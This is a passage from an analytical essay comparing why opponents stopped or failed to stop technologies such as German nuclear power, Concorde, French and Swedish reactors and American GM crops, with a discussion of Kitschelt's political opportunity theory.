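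After the 2009 election, Merkel formed a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP), who also wanted to keep the reactors running. In autumn 2010 their government extended the operating lives of seven reactors by eight years and the other ten by 14. It kept the ban on new plants, describing nuclear power as a bridge to renewable energy. About 40,000 people protested in Berlin. The extension took effect in December and lasted three months.

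### From Fukushima to the Bundestag vote

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling system at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the fuel in three of its six reactors melted. The next day about 60,000 people formed a 45-kilometre human chain from the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant to Stuttgart, the capital of Baden-Württemberg. They had planned the chain weeks before as a protest against the lifetime extension.

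On Monday 14 March Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day she announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for the same period. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service after technical faults and stayed off. The German states supervise nuclear plants. Conservatives led all five states that had to give the orders, so nobody who could have refused wanted to. The Bundestag did not vote on the temporary shutdown. In 2013 a court found that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it shut down the two reactors at Biblis, but by then parliament had closed them permanently.

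On 22 March Merkel announced an Ethics Commission on a safe energy supply. Its chairmen were Klaus Töpfer, a former CDU environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, the head of the main research funding body. The other members included bishops, philosophers, a trade union leader and an industrial executive, but nobody from the companies that ran the reactors. The government asked the commission what risks society should accept, and left technical questions to the existing Reactor Safety Commission.

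Baden-Württemberg voted on 27 March, one day after some of the largest anti-nuclear demonstrations in German history. The CDU had governed this rich, conservative state for 58 years, and its premier, Stefan Mappus, was a prominent supporter of nuclear power. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24 percent. They and the SPD together won 71 seats, against 67 for the CDU and FDP, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green premier of any German state.

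Merkel's coalition agreed on the exit on 30 May, the same day the Ethics Commission published its recommendation to leave nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June the Bundestag approved the new law by 513 votes to 79. The Left Party voted against it because it wanted a faster exit and a ban in the constitution. The eight reactors that were already off never restarted, and the law set a closing date for each of the other nine, between 2015 and the end of 2022.

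Germany could switch off so many reactors at once partly because it trades a lot of electricity with its neighbours, according to *Green governments* (2020), a study of Kretschmann's first government. Germany also shut down the old reactors in spring, when demand for electricity was falling.

### What the public thought

The Fukushima accident made nuclear power, already unpopular in Germany, even less popular. In GlobeScan polls, the share of Germans who opposed building new reactors rose from 73 percent in 2005 to 90 percent in 2011, after the accident. Some of that increase may have come before Fukushima. After Fukushima, 82 percent supported both the phase-out and an expansion of renewable energy, according to a survey cited in *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn*.

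The 2005 figure matters more for explaining the exit. In most countries with reactors, a politician who wanted to close them in 2011 would have had to persuade a divided public. In Germany, a large majority already opposed new reactors, and the extension Merkel was defending had never been popular. A 2002 law had also set out how to close the existing reactors, and two parties had promised to do it.

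### Why Merkel changed course

Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her view of the risk. She told the Bundestag in June 2011 that people could accept the remaining risk of nuclear power only if they were convinced that, as far as anyone could judge, the worst would not happen. She had believed it would not happen in a country with high safety standards, and Japan had such standards. Michael Sailer, a nuclear expert at the Öko-Institut, describes the same shift in the institute's *A twilight technology*. He says that before 2011, many supporters of nuclear power had insisted that only a badly built Soviet reactor could cause a disaster like Chernobyl.

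The technical evidence gave little support for closing eight reactors in particular. Germany has no tsunamis and few strong earthquakes. In May the Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been, although it found some of the older ones poorly protected against a plane crash. Merkel could reply that she doubted how far such assessments could be trusted, since Japanese experts had given similar assurances. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why she acted within three days, when nobody yet knew exactly what had gone wrong in Japan.

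The Baden-Württemberg election explains the speed much better. On 14 March, the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle of the FDP, met industry leaders. According to minutes leaked a few days before the vote, he told them that the coming state elections were putting pressure on politicians and that their decisions were therefore not always rational. Brüderle denied saying this. Even without the minutes, it's hard to believe that a chancellor would ignore an election less than two weeks away in one of her party's strongholds, where four of Germany's 17 reactors stood.

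But the election can't be the whole explanation either. After the CDU lost it, Merkel could have let the three-month moratorium run out and restarted the old reactors, but she made the exit permanent. One reason is that the electoral threat had grown. In spring 2011 the Greens were level with the SPD in some national polls, and the CDU would have had trouble forming a coalition with either party while it defended nuclear power. Merkel adopted the opponents' main demand, which took away an issue that had helped the Greens win elections for thirty years.

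Others see the 2011 decision as a return to the earlier law after a brief deviation. The laws themselves support this reading.

| Law | How it limited the reactors | When the last one would close |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 phase-out | A fixed amount of electricity each, equal to about 32 years of operation | Around 2022 |
| 2010 extension | More electricity, equal to 8 or 14 extra years | Mid-2030s |
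| 2011 phase-out | A closing date for each reactor | End of 2022 |

Even the immediate shutdown took several years of operation from only one of the eight reactors, Krümmel, compared with the 2002 agreement. Krümmel had opened in 1984, but the other seven had opened between 1975 and 1980, so their 32 years would have ended between 2007 and 2012. The political change was larger. The CDU and FDP, which had opposed the phase-out in 2002 and promised to undo it, wrote it themselves in 2011, which left no large party that wanted to repeal it.

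The three explanations fit together fairly well. The election probably decided the timing, and the earlier law provided a ready-made plan. Merkel may well have sincerely changed her mind too, but most voters and two opposition parties were already pushing her in that direction.

### What would have happened without Fukushima

Without the accident, the extension would almost certainly have survived until the 2013 election. After that its future was doubtful. The SPD and the Greens had promised to repeal it, and Merkel's party would have needed one of them as a coalition partner if the FDP had done badly. States that the two parties governed had also challenged the extension in the Constitutional Court, because the government had passed it without the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states.

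Germany would therefore probably have left nuclear power even without Fukushima, though later and perhaps not completely. No utility was planning new reactors, and the ban on building them was still in force. Some of the newer plants might well have still been running in 2022, when Russia cut off most of its gas supply to Germany, and the government would then have found it very hard to close them.

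The accident would also have had much less effect without the movement. Most countries with reactors kept them after Fukushima, including France, which has by far the largest nuclear programme in Europe. In Germany, Fukushima was a trigger event in a country where opponents had spent 36 years building a party, research institutes and a majority. It mainly made the exit faster and brought the conservatives into it. The movement since Wyhl had a far larger effect, because without it the Green party would not have been in government in 1998 and there would very likely have been no phase-out law to go back to.

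### What replaced the reactors

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022). The economists used hourly data on German power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because pollution from burning fossil fuels shortens people's lives. An earlier version, from 2019, estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a total cost of $12 billion a year. The totals depend heavily on the monetary value assigned to a life.

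Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the exit was worth it. Supporters of the exit reply that health systems and insurers cannot cope with an accident like Chernobyl or Fukushima, so the damage is hard to compare with that from ordinary pollution. But the pollution harmed people every year, while a serious accident in Germany was unlikely in any given year.

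Other writers stress how fast renewable power grew. Morris (2019), in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously*, points out that German nuclear output fell by 64.6 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) between 2010 and 2018, while wind and solar output rose by 91.8 TWh. Emissions from the power sector fell by more than 15 percent between 2010 and 2017. These figures refute the claim, common in the United States at the time, that German emissions had risen because of the exit. They are consistent with the findings of Jarvis and colleagues, who compared Germany with a hypothetical Germany that had kept its reactors. If wind and solar had grown just as much and the lost 64.6 TWh of nuclear output had been kept to replace coal, Germany would have emitted roughly 50 million tonnes less carbon dioxide in 2018.

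The dispute then depends on whether wind and solar would have grown as much with the reactors still running. Morris says they would not have, and calls the opposite view "revisionist history". He compares Germany with France, which kept its reactors and added only 27.4 TWh of wind and solar in the same years. A large nuclear fleet leaves less room for other sources, and many Germans had argued before 2011 that nuclear and renewable power did not fit together. But a 2000 law guaranteed German producers of renewable power a fixed price and a buyer, whether or not the nuclear plants kept running. The Merkel government's plan to extend the reactors' lives also set a target of 35 percent renewable electricity by 2020, and the government kept that target after Fukushima. So the exit probably sped up renewables somewhat, but most of the growth would very likely have happened anyway.

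Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, tried to measure the phase-out's whole effect on emissions, including that of any boost to renewables. They built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries with nuclear power. Its emissions per person had closely followed Germany's from 1990 to 2010. Czechia made up 52 percent of it and the Netherlands 31 percent, with smaller shares for France, Sweden and Spain. After 2011 the real Germany emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than the synthetic one. The gap began to close in 2017 and had practically disappeared by 2021. A related method put the gap at about half a tonne per person per year from 2011 to 2017, or some 40 million tonnes a year for the whole country.

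There are good reasons to be careful with this result. More than half of the extra emissions in the second calculation came from oil. Germans burn oil mainly in cars and boilers and make little electricity from it, so the nuclear exit is unlikely to have caused those emissions. Czechia and the Netherlands sell electricity to Germany. If their power plants burned more coal or gas to replace German reactors, the synthetic Germany's emissions rose too, and the comparison understates the effect. When Loiacono and colleagues left Czechia out, a noticeable gap remained in 2021. They also cite a study by Renuart and Li that applied the same method to total emissions up to 2019 and found that the gap did not close.

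The studies agree that fossil fuels filled much of the gap in the first years, but disagree about the later ones. Even if the gap later closed, the carbon dioxide emitted before then is still in the atmosphere, and the pollution had already killed people. These harms come from giving up nuclear power altogether, and the 2011 decision caused only part of them, because most of the same reactors would have closed at about the same time under the 2002 law.

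### Compensation

The utilities sued over the 2011 law. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the exit was lawful but that the government had to make up for two kinds of loss. Some companies could no longer generate all the electricity that the 2002 law had promised them, and some had invested in their plants between the extension and the accident because they trusted the extension law. The court awarded nothing for the extra years themselves, because politicians had granted them and the utilities had not earned them.

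The two sides argued for another four years. In March 2021 they agreed on €2.4 billion, according to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout* (2021). More than half went to the Swedish state company Vattenfall, which dropped a separate international tribunal case demanding several billion euros from Germany. The sum, paid once, comes to about €30 per German and is smaller than the lowest estimate of one year's damage from pollution. A sudden exit would probably have cost taxpayers much more if Schröder's government had not first negotiated the 2002 limits with the companies.

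### The energy crisis and the last closures

Three reactors closed at the end of 2021, leaving Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, which were due to close a year later. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries, and energy prices soared. The governing coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the FDP could not agree on how long to keep the plants available. The Greens were willing to keep two of them in reserve for the winter, while the FDP wanted all three to run until 2024. In October 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the SPD overruled both parties and ordered all three to run until mid-April 2023.

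By August 2022, public opinion had moved a long way toward keeping the plants open. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, only 15 percent wanted them to close on schedule, while 41 percent wanted to keep them for a few more months and another 41 percent for longer. This support was not enough to save the plants. Nuclear power had likewise continued in the years after Chernobyl although a majority opposed it. The law set a closing date, and the plants would shut unless parliament changed it. Any change needed the agreement of the Greens, and closing nuclear plants was one of the party's founding aims. The utilities had also spent a decade preparing for the closure and had ordered no new fuel.

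The last closures caused little visible disruption. Nuclear power had supplied only about 6 percent of German electricity in 2022. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* reports that in the year after the closures, renewable output rose by more than 30 TWh, slightly more than the three plants produced in their last year. Output from fossil fuels fell from 210 to about 160 TWh, and coal use was at its lowest in more than half a century. The consultancy Prognos estimated that keeping the reactors running would have lowered wholesale prices in 2024 by only 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 1 percent of an average household's bill. Germany's main business association expected a larger effect on prices once the economy recovered and demand rose.

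These figures make the exit look better than it was. Germany went from net exports of 21 TWh to net imports of 22 TWh, a swing larger than the output of the last three reactors. Some generation had moved abroad, although most of the imports came from Scandinavia, which has plenty of hydropower and wind. Imports were often cheaper than electricity from German coal, and industry was using less power in a weak economy. If the reactors had stayed on, coal and gas output could have fallen further.

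### The calls to restart

By the first anniversary many Germans regretted the exit. In a 2024 survey for the price comparison website Verivox, 51 percent agreed that it had been a mistake, and 28 percent fully supported it. The CDU's secretary general, Carsten Linnemann, called it a "historic mistake", although his party had written the 2011 law. In April 2024 the CDU and CSU asked parliament to stop the dismantling of the last three plants so that a later government could decide their future.

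The Christian Democrats have led the government since May 2025, under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, but they govern in coalition with the SPD, and the coalition agreement contains no plan to restart a reactor. In March 2026 the far-right Alternative for Germany, now the largest opposition party, proposed a return to nuclear power in parliament. In June a group of former plant managers wrote to Merz that restarting the reactors was technically feasible, as World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports. They relied on a study by the Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a German association that campaigns for nuclear power, which concluded that the industry could modernise up to 14 reactors. But the managers conceded in their letter that the companies that own the plants have no interest in running them again under present rules.

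The government has shown more interest in small modular reactors, which companies hope to build in factories. But experts in the economy ministry apparently doubt that the reactors are ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026).

Merz's government may not have ruled out a restart for good. In December 2026, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* still treated Germany as the big open question in Europe's return to nuclear power. Parliament would have to change the Atomic Energy Act to allow any restart, and the SPD could block that for as long as the coalition lasts. Meanwhile, the plants' owners are dismantling them. The study behind the managers' letter assumes that dismantling will stop in January 2027, and each further year of it makes a restart slower and more expensive.

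## Where the same technologies survived opposition

The supersonic airliner, nuclear power and GM crops all survived opposition in some countries. Britain and France flew Concorde for 27 years, and France built the nuclear programme it had planned. Sweden promised to close its reactors but now wants new ones. American farmers grow GM varieties on most of their maize, soybean and cotton land. If a technology stopped in one country and survived in another, the technology alone cannot explain the outcome, but it is hard to tell which of the many differences between the countries mattered.

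### Concorde

The Concorde had most of the same weaknesses as the Boeing 2707, including noise, high fuel use and a sonic boom. Passengers and cargo made up about 6 percent of its weight, compared with 20 percent for a Boeing 747. By 1973, spending had reached roughly five times the first estimate of £150 million to £170 million.

Britain tried to leave the Concorde project in October 1964, when Harold Wilson's new Labour government, which was short of money, told France that it wanted to reconsider. But the 1962 agreement between the two countries had the status of a treaty and contained no terms for withdrawal. France could have sued for hundreds of millions in damages at the International Court of Justice, so Britain stayed. The French government wanted to continue because it cared more about prestige and making French industry less dependent on American technology than about profit.

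Public opposition was also weaker in Europe. In Britain a schoolteacher, Richard Wiggs, ran the Anti-Concorde Project, which bought newspaper advertisements against the plane, much as William Shurcliff's league did in the United States. But British and French voters felt less strongly about the issue than Americans, according to *Supersonic flight* (1971), an editorial that The Press published a few days after Congress rejected the SST. European opponents also had fewer ways to stop the plane. American legislators could vote against Nixon's aircraft without bringing down his government. In Britain and France the government normally controlled a majority in parliament, so opponents had to persuade ministers, and the treaty made it expensive for British ministers to cancel.

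The treaty explains why Britain did not cancel the Concorde in 1964, when the government wanted to and few voters cared either way. Nobody knows whether it would have prevented cancellation if Britain had faced a campaign as strong as the American one.

The editorial also predicted that American airports would refuse the Concorde, which nearly happened. In February 1976 the US transportation secretary, William Coleman, allowed a 16-month trial of flights to Washington and New York. The federal government owned Dulles airport, near Washington, and flights there began in May. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which answers to the governors of those two states, ran Kennedy airport in New York, and in March it banned the plane. Nearby residents had campaigned for the ban, and they later clogged the airport's roads with convoys of cars. British Airways and Air France sued. In 1977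 federal courts ruled that the Port Authority could set a reasonable noise limit but could not keep delaying a decision on a plane that met the existing limit. Flights to New York began that November, 20 months after the ban.

By then the Concorde had already failed commercially. Airlines had once held options on more than 70, but Pan American and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973. Only the British and French state airlines bought it, taking seven aircraft each, and their governments had paid for its development. A crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people. Flights resumed the next year, but with passenger numbers low and maintenance costs rising, both airlines retired the plane in 2003.

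American opponents probably hurt the Concorde, since the ban on supersonic flight over land closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles. But the plane's range, payload and fuel costs would have put off most airlines anyway. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, did even worse, carrying passengers for only seven months in 1977 and 1978, although the government could ignore public opinion. Supersonic airliners therefore failed even where opponents lost or could not campaign, which supports the view that the American campaign mainly hastened the end of the Boeing 2707.

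### Nuclear power in France

In March 1974, a few months after the oil price soared, the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that France would start 13 large reactors within two years, with more to follow. Parliament did not vote on the plan. The state electricity company, EDF, ordered series of nearly identical reactors from a single manufacturer, which made construction fast. According to Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, France planned in 1974 to get 68 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, and by 1988 it got 70 percent. West Germany planned for 47 percent and reached 34 percent.

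In 1978 slightly more French people found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable than found it worthwhile, and France's anti-nuclear movement brought out more protesters than any other in Europe. On 31 July 1977 about 60,000 people marched on Creys-Malville, east of Lyon, the site of Superphénix, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it used. Riot police fired grenades, one of which killed a 31-year-old teacher, Vital Michalon. The clashes injured about a hundred other people and discouraged many people from joining later protests. Construction of Superphénix continued.

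At Plogoff, on the western tip of Brittany, most of the village resisted a planned nuclear plant. When the authorities opened a public inquiry in early 1980, local officials burned the documents, so the state displayed copies in vans guarded by riot police. Residents clashed with the police for six weeks. François Mitterrand, the Socialist candidate for president, promised to drop the plant, and his government did so in June 1981. Kolb uses Plogoff to distinguish stopping one plant from shrinking a national programme. Mitterrand's government cut the programme only slightly, because it expected a surplus of electricity.

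French opponents found no one who was both able and willing to stop the programme. Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist who studied the French and German movements, argues in Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* that the courts, the parties and the local governments all failed to carry the protest to policymakers. Opponents did try the courts, and Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France as well as in West Germany and the United States. The Communists, who were the Socialists' partners in government, firmly supported nuclear power. After 1981 the Socialists allowed local referendums on new plants, but these were only advisory and regional bodies could overrule them. The government and EDF also threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship.

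Many French people seem to have adjusted to a nuclear programme they could not change. In a poll after the Three Mile Island accident, more than 75 percent thought a similar accident could happen in France and that the public would not be told the truth about it, but 45 percent wanted to continue the programme and 37 percent opposed it. By 1987, a year after Chernobyl, France was the only one of eight countries studied by Koopmans and Duyvendak where supporters outnumbered opponents. They argue that the success or failure of anti-nuclear movements shaped public opinion more than the reverse, because people stop seeing something as a problem once it looks unalterable. The argument fits France well but Italy less well. Chernobyl is the obvious reason why opponents in Italy already led by 46 percentage points by 1987, three years before the country closed its last reactors.

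The French government's control over information may have helped too. After Chernobyl, officials in the German town of Kehl forbade children to play on the grass, and farmers left their lettuces in the ground. Across the Rhine, around Strasbourg, French officials declared very similar lettuces harmless. In Germany, several state and local governments contradicted the federal government's reassurances.

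France's lack of fuel probably does not explain the whole difference between it and Germany. France imported 75 percent of its energy, compared with 58 percent in Germany, according to Nelkin. But Denmark depended on imports more than either and built no reactors, and Kolb found no significant relationship between import dependence and abandoned reactors. The comparison with Germany shows that large protests are not enough to stop reactors, but it cannot separate the effect of France's centralised state from that of the agreement among its main parties, because France had both.

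In 1997 the Greens joined a French government for the first time, under Lionel Jospin, and one of their conditions was closing Superphénix, the reactor that Michalon had died protesting against. The government closed it, although French institutions were nearly as centralised as in 1977. Superphénix had also been expensive and unreliable, so Jospin gave up much less by closing it than he would have by closing an ordinary reactor.

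### Sweden's promised phase-out

Opponents of nuclear power in Sweden had the support of a large party, the Centre Party, from early on. In 1976 the party made nuclear power an election issue and helped end more than 40 years of Social Democratic government, but its own coalition soon let a new reactor go ahead. After Three Mile Island, the Social Democrats, who supported nuclear power, called for a referendum to keep the subject out of the 1979 election. Swedes chose among three options in the vote on 23 March 1980.

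| Option | Main supporters | Proposal | Votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Conservatives | Use at most 12 reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity allows | 18.9 |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, with energy saving and more public ownership of power plants | 39.1 |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and Communists | Start no more reactors and close the six already running within ten years | 38.7 |

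The other 3.3 percent of the ballots were blank. The vote showed that 58 percent preferred to double the number of reactors before closing any, but not how many Swedes wanted to keep nuclear power permanently, because none of the options offered that.

Sweden's parliament then decided that the last nuclear reactor should close by 2010, but it did not set a date for each one. The twelfth reactor started up in 1985. After Chernobyl the government planned to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but it later dropped the plan. In 1997 politicians abandoned the 2010 deadline, although they made the owner close the two reactors at Barsebäck, just across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. The owners closed four more by the end of 2020 because low electricity prices and a special tax had made them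 unprofitable, and six remain.

Sweden now plans to expand nuclear power. Since January 2024 the law has allowed more than ten reactors and let them be built at new sites. In 2023 the government planned for new capacity equal to at least two large reactors by 2035 and up to ten by 2045 (World Nuclear News, *Swedish government budgets for nuclear new-build*). The state has agreed to take a 60 percent stake in a company that wants to build reactors at Ringhals, on the west coast (Swedish Ministry of Finance, *Sweden takes next major step towards new nuclear power*, 2026). Rolls-Royce SMR is to supply three small reactors (Vattenfall, 2026). The European Commission still has to approve the state aid and will probably not decide until late 2027 (World Nuclear News, *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft*).

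In November 2026 the four parties that had agreed to form Sweden's next government, including the Centre Party, said the nuclear expansion would continue (Cunnane, 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*). An official inquiry has proposed that the state compensate companies if political decisions close their reactors (Regeringskansliet, 2026, *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas till följd av politiska beslut*). This would make a future phase-out more expensive, much as the treaty made it expensive for Britain to leave the Concorde project.

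Austria and Sweden held equally close referendums on nuclear power less than a year and a half apart. The outcomes differed so much largely because Austria was voting on a single plant that had never run, so a no vote kept it shut at once. Sweden already relied on six reactors, and the winning option delayed their closure so long that most of the politicians who promised it would have retired well before then.

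A comparison with Germany suggests why the Swedish promise was easier to break. The German law of 2002 limited each reactor separately, and the Greens, who had fought for the law, still defended it. In Sweden, the parties that won the referendum mostly liked nuclear power, and the Centre Party later changed its mind. It is less clear why Swedish voters became friendlier to nuclear power while Germans stayed hostile for so long. Fallout from Chernobyl does not explain the difference, since the average radiation dose was broadly similar in the two countries.

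Opposition in Sweden still had a large effect. The country has not started up a new reactor for more than 40 years.

### Kitschelt's explanation

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt proposed the best-known general explanation for differences like these. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), he compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The movements had much the same goals and recruited similar people, so he looked to their countries' political systems to explain why their results differed.

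Kitschelt rated each system on its openness to new demands and its capacity to carry out policy. A system is more open if several parties can take up a demand, parliament acts independently of the government, and new groups have easy access to ministries. Its capacity is greater if the state is centralised, the government has a strong hold over the industry concerned, and the courts rarely interfere.

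In Kitschelt's theory, how opponents behave depends on how open the political system is. Kitschelt expected them to lobby, stand in elections and attend hearings in an open system, and to hold demonstrations and occupy sites in a closed one. What they can achieve depends on the state's capacity. A strong state can change course if opponents persuade it and carry on if they do not, while opponents can obstruct a weak state even without persuading it. Kitschelt also expected closed systems to produce more pressure for change in the political system itself, such as new parties, because existing parties would not respond to opponents.

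Delays to nuclear plants fit this well. The table shows the average delay, as of 1984, for reactors due to be finished between 1976 and 1980.

| Country | Openness | Capacity | Average delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open | Weak | 86 |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 56 |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 26 |
| France | Closed | Strong | 16 |

Capacity seems to have mattered more than openness. The two open countries differ by 60 months and the two closed ones by 40, whereas countries with equal capacity differ by only 30 and 10 months. Kitschelt found no case of an appeals court permanently revoking a nuclear licence in the United States or West Germany, so opponents there won delays rather than final victories. He also considered a rival theory, that governments protect nuclear power when their country lacks strong domestic energy companies. This would explain France and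 the United States, but West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, and both retreated from nuclear power.

Critics have attacked almost every part of Kitschelt's scheme. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, objects that it mixes permanent institutions with the balance of power among parties, which can change at the next election. Looking only at institutions, Kriesi considers West Germany fairly open, because it has a federal system and strong courts. He adds that the features that make a state open usually also make it weak. Federalism and powerful courts give opponents more ways to influence decisions and make it harder for the government to carry them out. If he is right, the two qualities Kitschelt separates, a state's openness and its strength, are largely a single quality.

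Kriesi's own distinction, between movements that want to prevent something and movements that want the state to do something new, is more useful for understanding how technologies are stopped. A weak state helps only the first kind, because movements can block it but it lacks the ability to carry out what they ask for. Opponents of a planned reactor therefore have an advantage in a weak state that campaigners for a new welfare programme do not.

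A more basic problem is that Kitschelt had only one country for each of his four combinations, so any other difference between France and the United States could have produced the same table. In the 18 countries that Kolb compared, conflict among the parties mattered more than open institutions. Meyer (2004) says in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, a review of this research, that the model gains clarity by simplifying much of what shapes a movement over time. Rucht finds in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, which covers the United States, France and West Germany, that the concept is too simple to account for the variety of groups and tactics. The French lawsuits are one example, since opponents in a closed system should have had little reason to go to court.

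Later writers tried to repair the theory by adding allies, divisions among leaders and much else to the list of "opportunities". Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, complain that scholars have stretched the idea to cover many different things. If any favourable circumstance counts as an opportunity, the theory can explain every outcome afterwards but predict very little.

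Kitschelt's ratings also could not have predicted the outcomes in the four countries. Sweden, whose system he thought most able to absorb the opponents' demands, adopted a phase-out and then abandoned it. Germany closed every reactor after years of stalemate. His expectation about new parties was more accurate for Germany, where the Greens eventually wrote the phase-out law. France's political system was also closed to opponents, but its Greens stayed small, partly because its electoral system gives small parties few seats unless a larger party helps them.

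### Genetically modified crops in the United States

GM crops are a good test of Kitschelt's theory outside nuclear power. He rated the American political system as open and weak, and opponents used it to delay reactors by an average of seven years. GM crops passed through the same system with little resistance.

In 1986 the American government decided that existing agencies could regulate genetic engineering under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture checks whether a new crop could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates plants that make their own insecticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food safety. The biotechnology industry and many scientists had argued that how a plant was made did not matter if the product was the same. Skogstad explains that this view prevailed, so GM foods that are "substantially equivalent" to ordinary ones need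 no special approval before they go on sale. Companies usually consulted the FDA anyway. Elected politicians did not vote on each crop, as ministers did in the EU, so opponents could not assemble a blocking minority.

Farmers adopted GM crops quickly. Large-scale planting began in 1996, and by 2000 GM varieties covered 54 percent of soybean land, 61 percent of cotton land and 25 percent of maize land. The share is now above 90 percent for all three.

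Most American shoppers did not notice that they were eating GM food. In a 2006 poll for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, only 26 percent of Americans thought they had ever eaten it, although nearly all of them must have. Two events could have changed this. In 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that pollen from Bt maize could kill the caterpillars of the monarch butterfly, one of the country's best-loved insects, though later studies found little danger in the field. In 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animals, in taco shells, and companies recalled about 300 products. The maker withdrew StarLink, but farmers kept planting more of the other GM varieties, which suggests that a widely reported scandal is not enough to turn the public against a technology.

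American opponents did win where a few buyers controlled the market. Monsanto stopped selling a GM potato in 2001, after McDonald's and other large buyers refused it, and dropped a GM wheat in 2004, largely because foreign customers did not want it. Lawsuits also caused delays. In 2007 a judge halted new planting of GM alfalfa, a fodder crop, because the government had not properly studied its environmental effects, and farmers could not resume until 2011. Consistent with Kitschelt's theory, American opponents had ways to obstruct GM crops, but they had far fewer angry voters and customers behind them than opponents in Europe did.

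It is hard to say why Europe reacted differently from the United States. Americans had not been through the BSE scandal, and they trusted their food regulators more. Their farmers were also benefiting from the crops within a few years, which gave the technology defenders in every farming state. But the farmers' support cannot explain how the dispute started, because the first GM soybeans reached shops on both continents at about the same time. The comparison shows that Europe's reaction did not follow from the crops themselves, but it cannot separate the effects of the law, food scandals and the campaigns.

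The largest American fight over GM food came much later and concerned labels. In 2012 Californians rejected compulsory labels by about 51 to 49 percent, after food and seed companies spent some $46 million opposing them, around five times as much as supporters spent. Oregon rejected them in 2014 by 837 votes. Vermont passed a labelling law that took effect in July 2016. That month Congress overrode it with a weaker national law, under pressure from the food industry, which did not want different rules in every state. Since 2022 companies have had to disclose "bioengineered" food, but they can do so through a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and the original rules exempted refined sugar and oil with no detectable modified DNA. European labels arrived when supermarkets could still switch to ordinary ingredients fairly easily, but by the time Americans got theirs, almost all the country's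 soybeans and maize were GM.

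## The conditions that separate stopped technologies from survivors

Eight conditions might explain why opponents stopped a technology in one country and failed to stop it in another:

- Veto point: opponents had a realistic chance of winning one that covered the whole country.
- State control: the technology depended on public money or permits.
- Elite allies: opponents had some in or near power.
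- Substitute: something else could do the same job, and few users would lose.
- Weak economics: the technology had doubtful prospects even without opposition.
- Trigger event: one occurred while many people already distrusted the technology or the officials in charge of it.
- Bearable loss: the country could afford to stop even if its rivals carried on.
- Early stage: opposition grew before the technology was in heavy use.

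The table compares the four stopped technologies with four that survived. "Disputed" means the evidence is mixed or the condition held only in part. All the marks are judgments, and reasonable people could disagree with some of them.

| Case | Veto point | State control | Elite allies | Substitute | Weak economics | Trigger event | Bearable loss | Early stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
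| American SST (stopped) | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Present | Present |
| Zwentendorf (stopped) | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| GM crops, Europe (stopped) | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Nuclear power, Germany (stopped) | Disputed | Present | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Absent |
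| Concorde (survived) | Absent | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Absent | Disputed | Present |
| Nuclear power, France (survived) | Absent | Present | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Disputed |
| Nuclear power, Sweden (survived) | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Absent |
| GM crops, United States (survived) | Disputed | Present | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Absent |

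### Allies and veto points

Whether opponents had elite allies comes closest to separating the stopped technologies from the survivors. Opponents of all four stopped technologies had such allies, while opponents of French nuclear power and American GM crops had very few. The Concorde is hard to classify, because British ministers wanted to cancel it in 1964, but only to save money. Swedish nuclear power is the clear exception. The Centre Party opposed it and led the government from 1976, yet the country kept its reactors and finished more.

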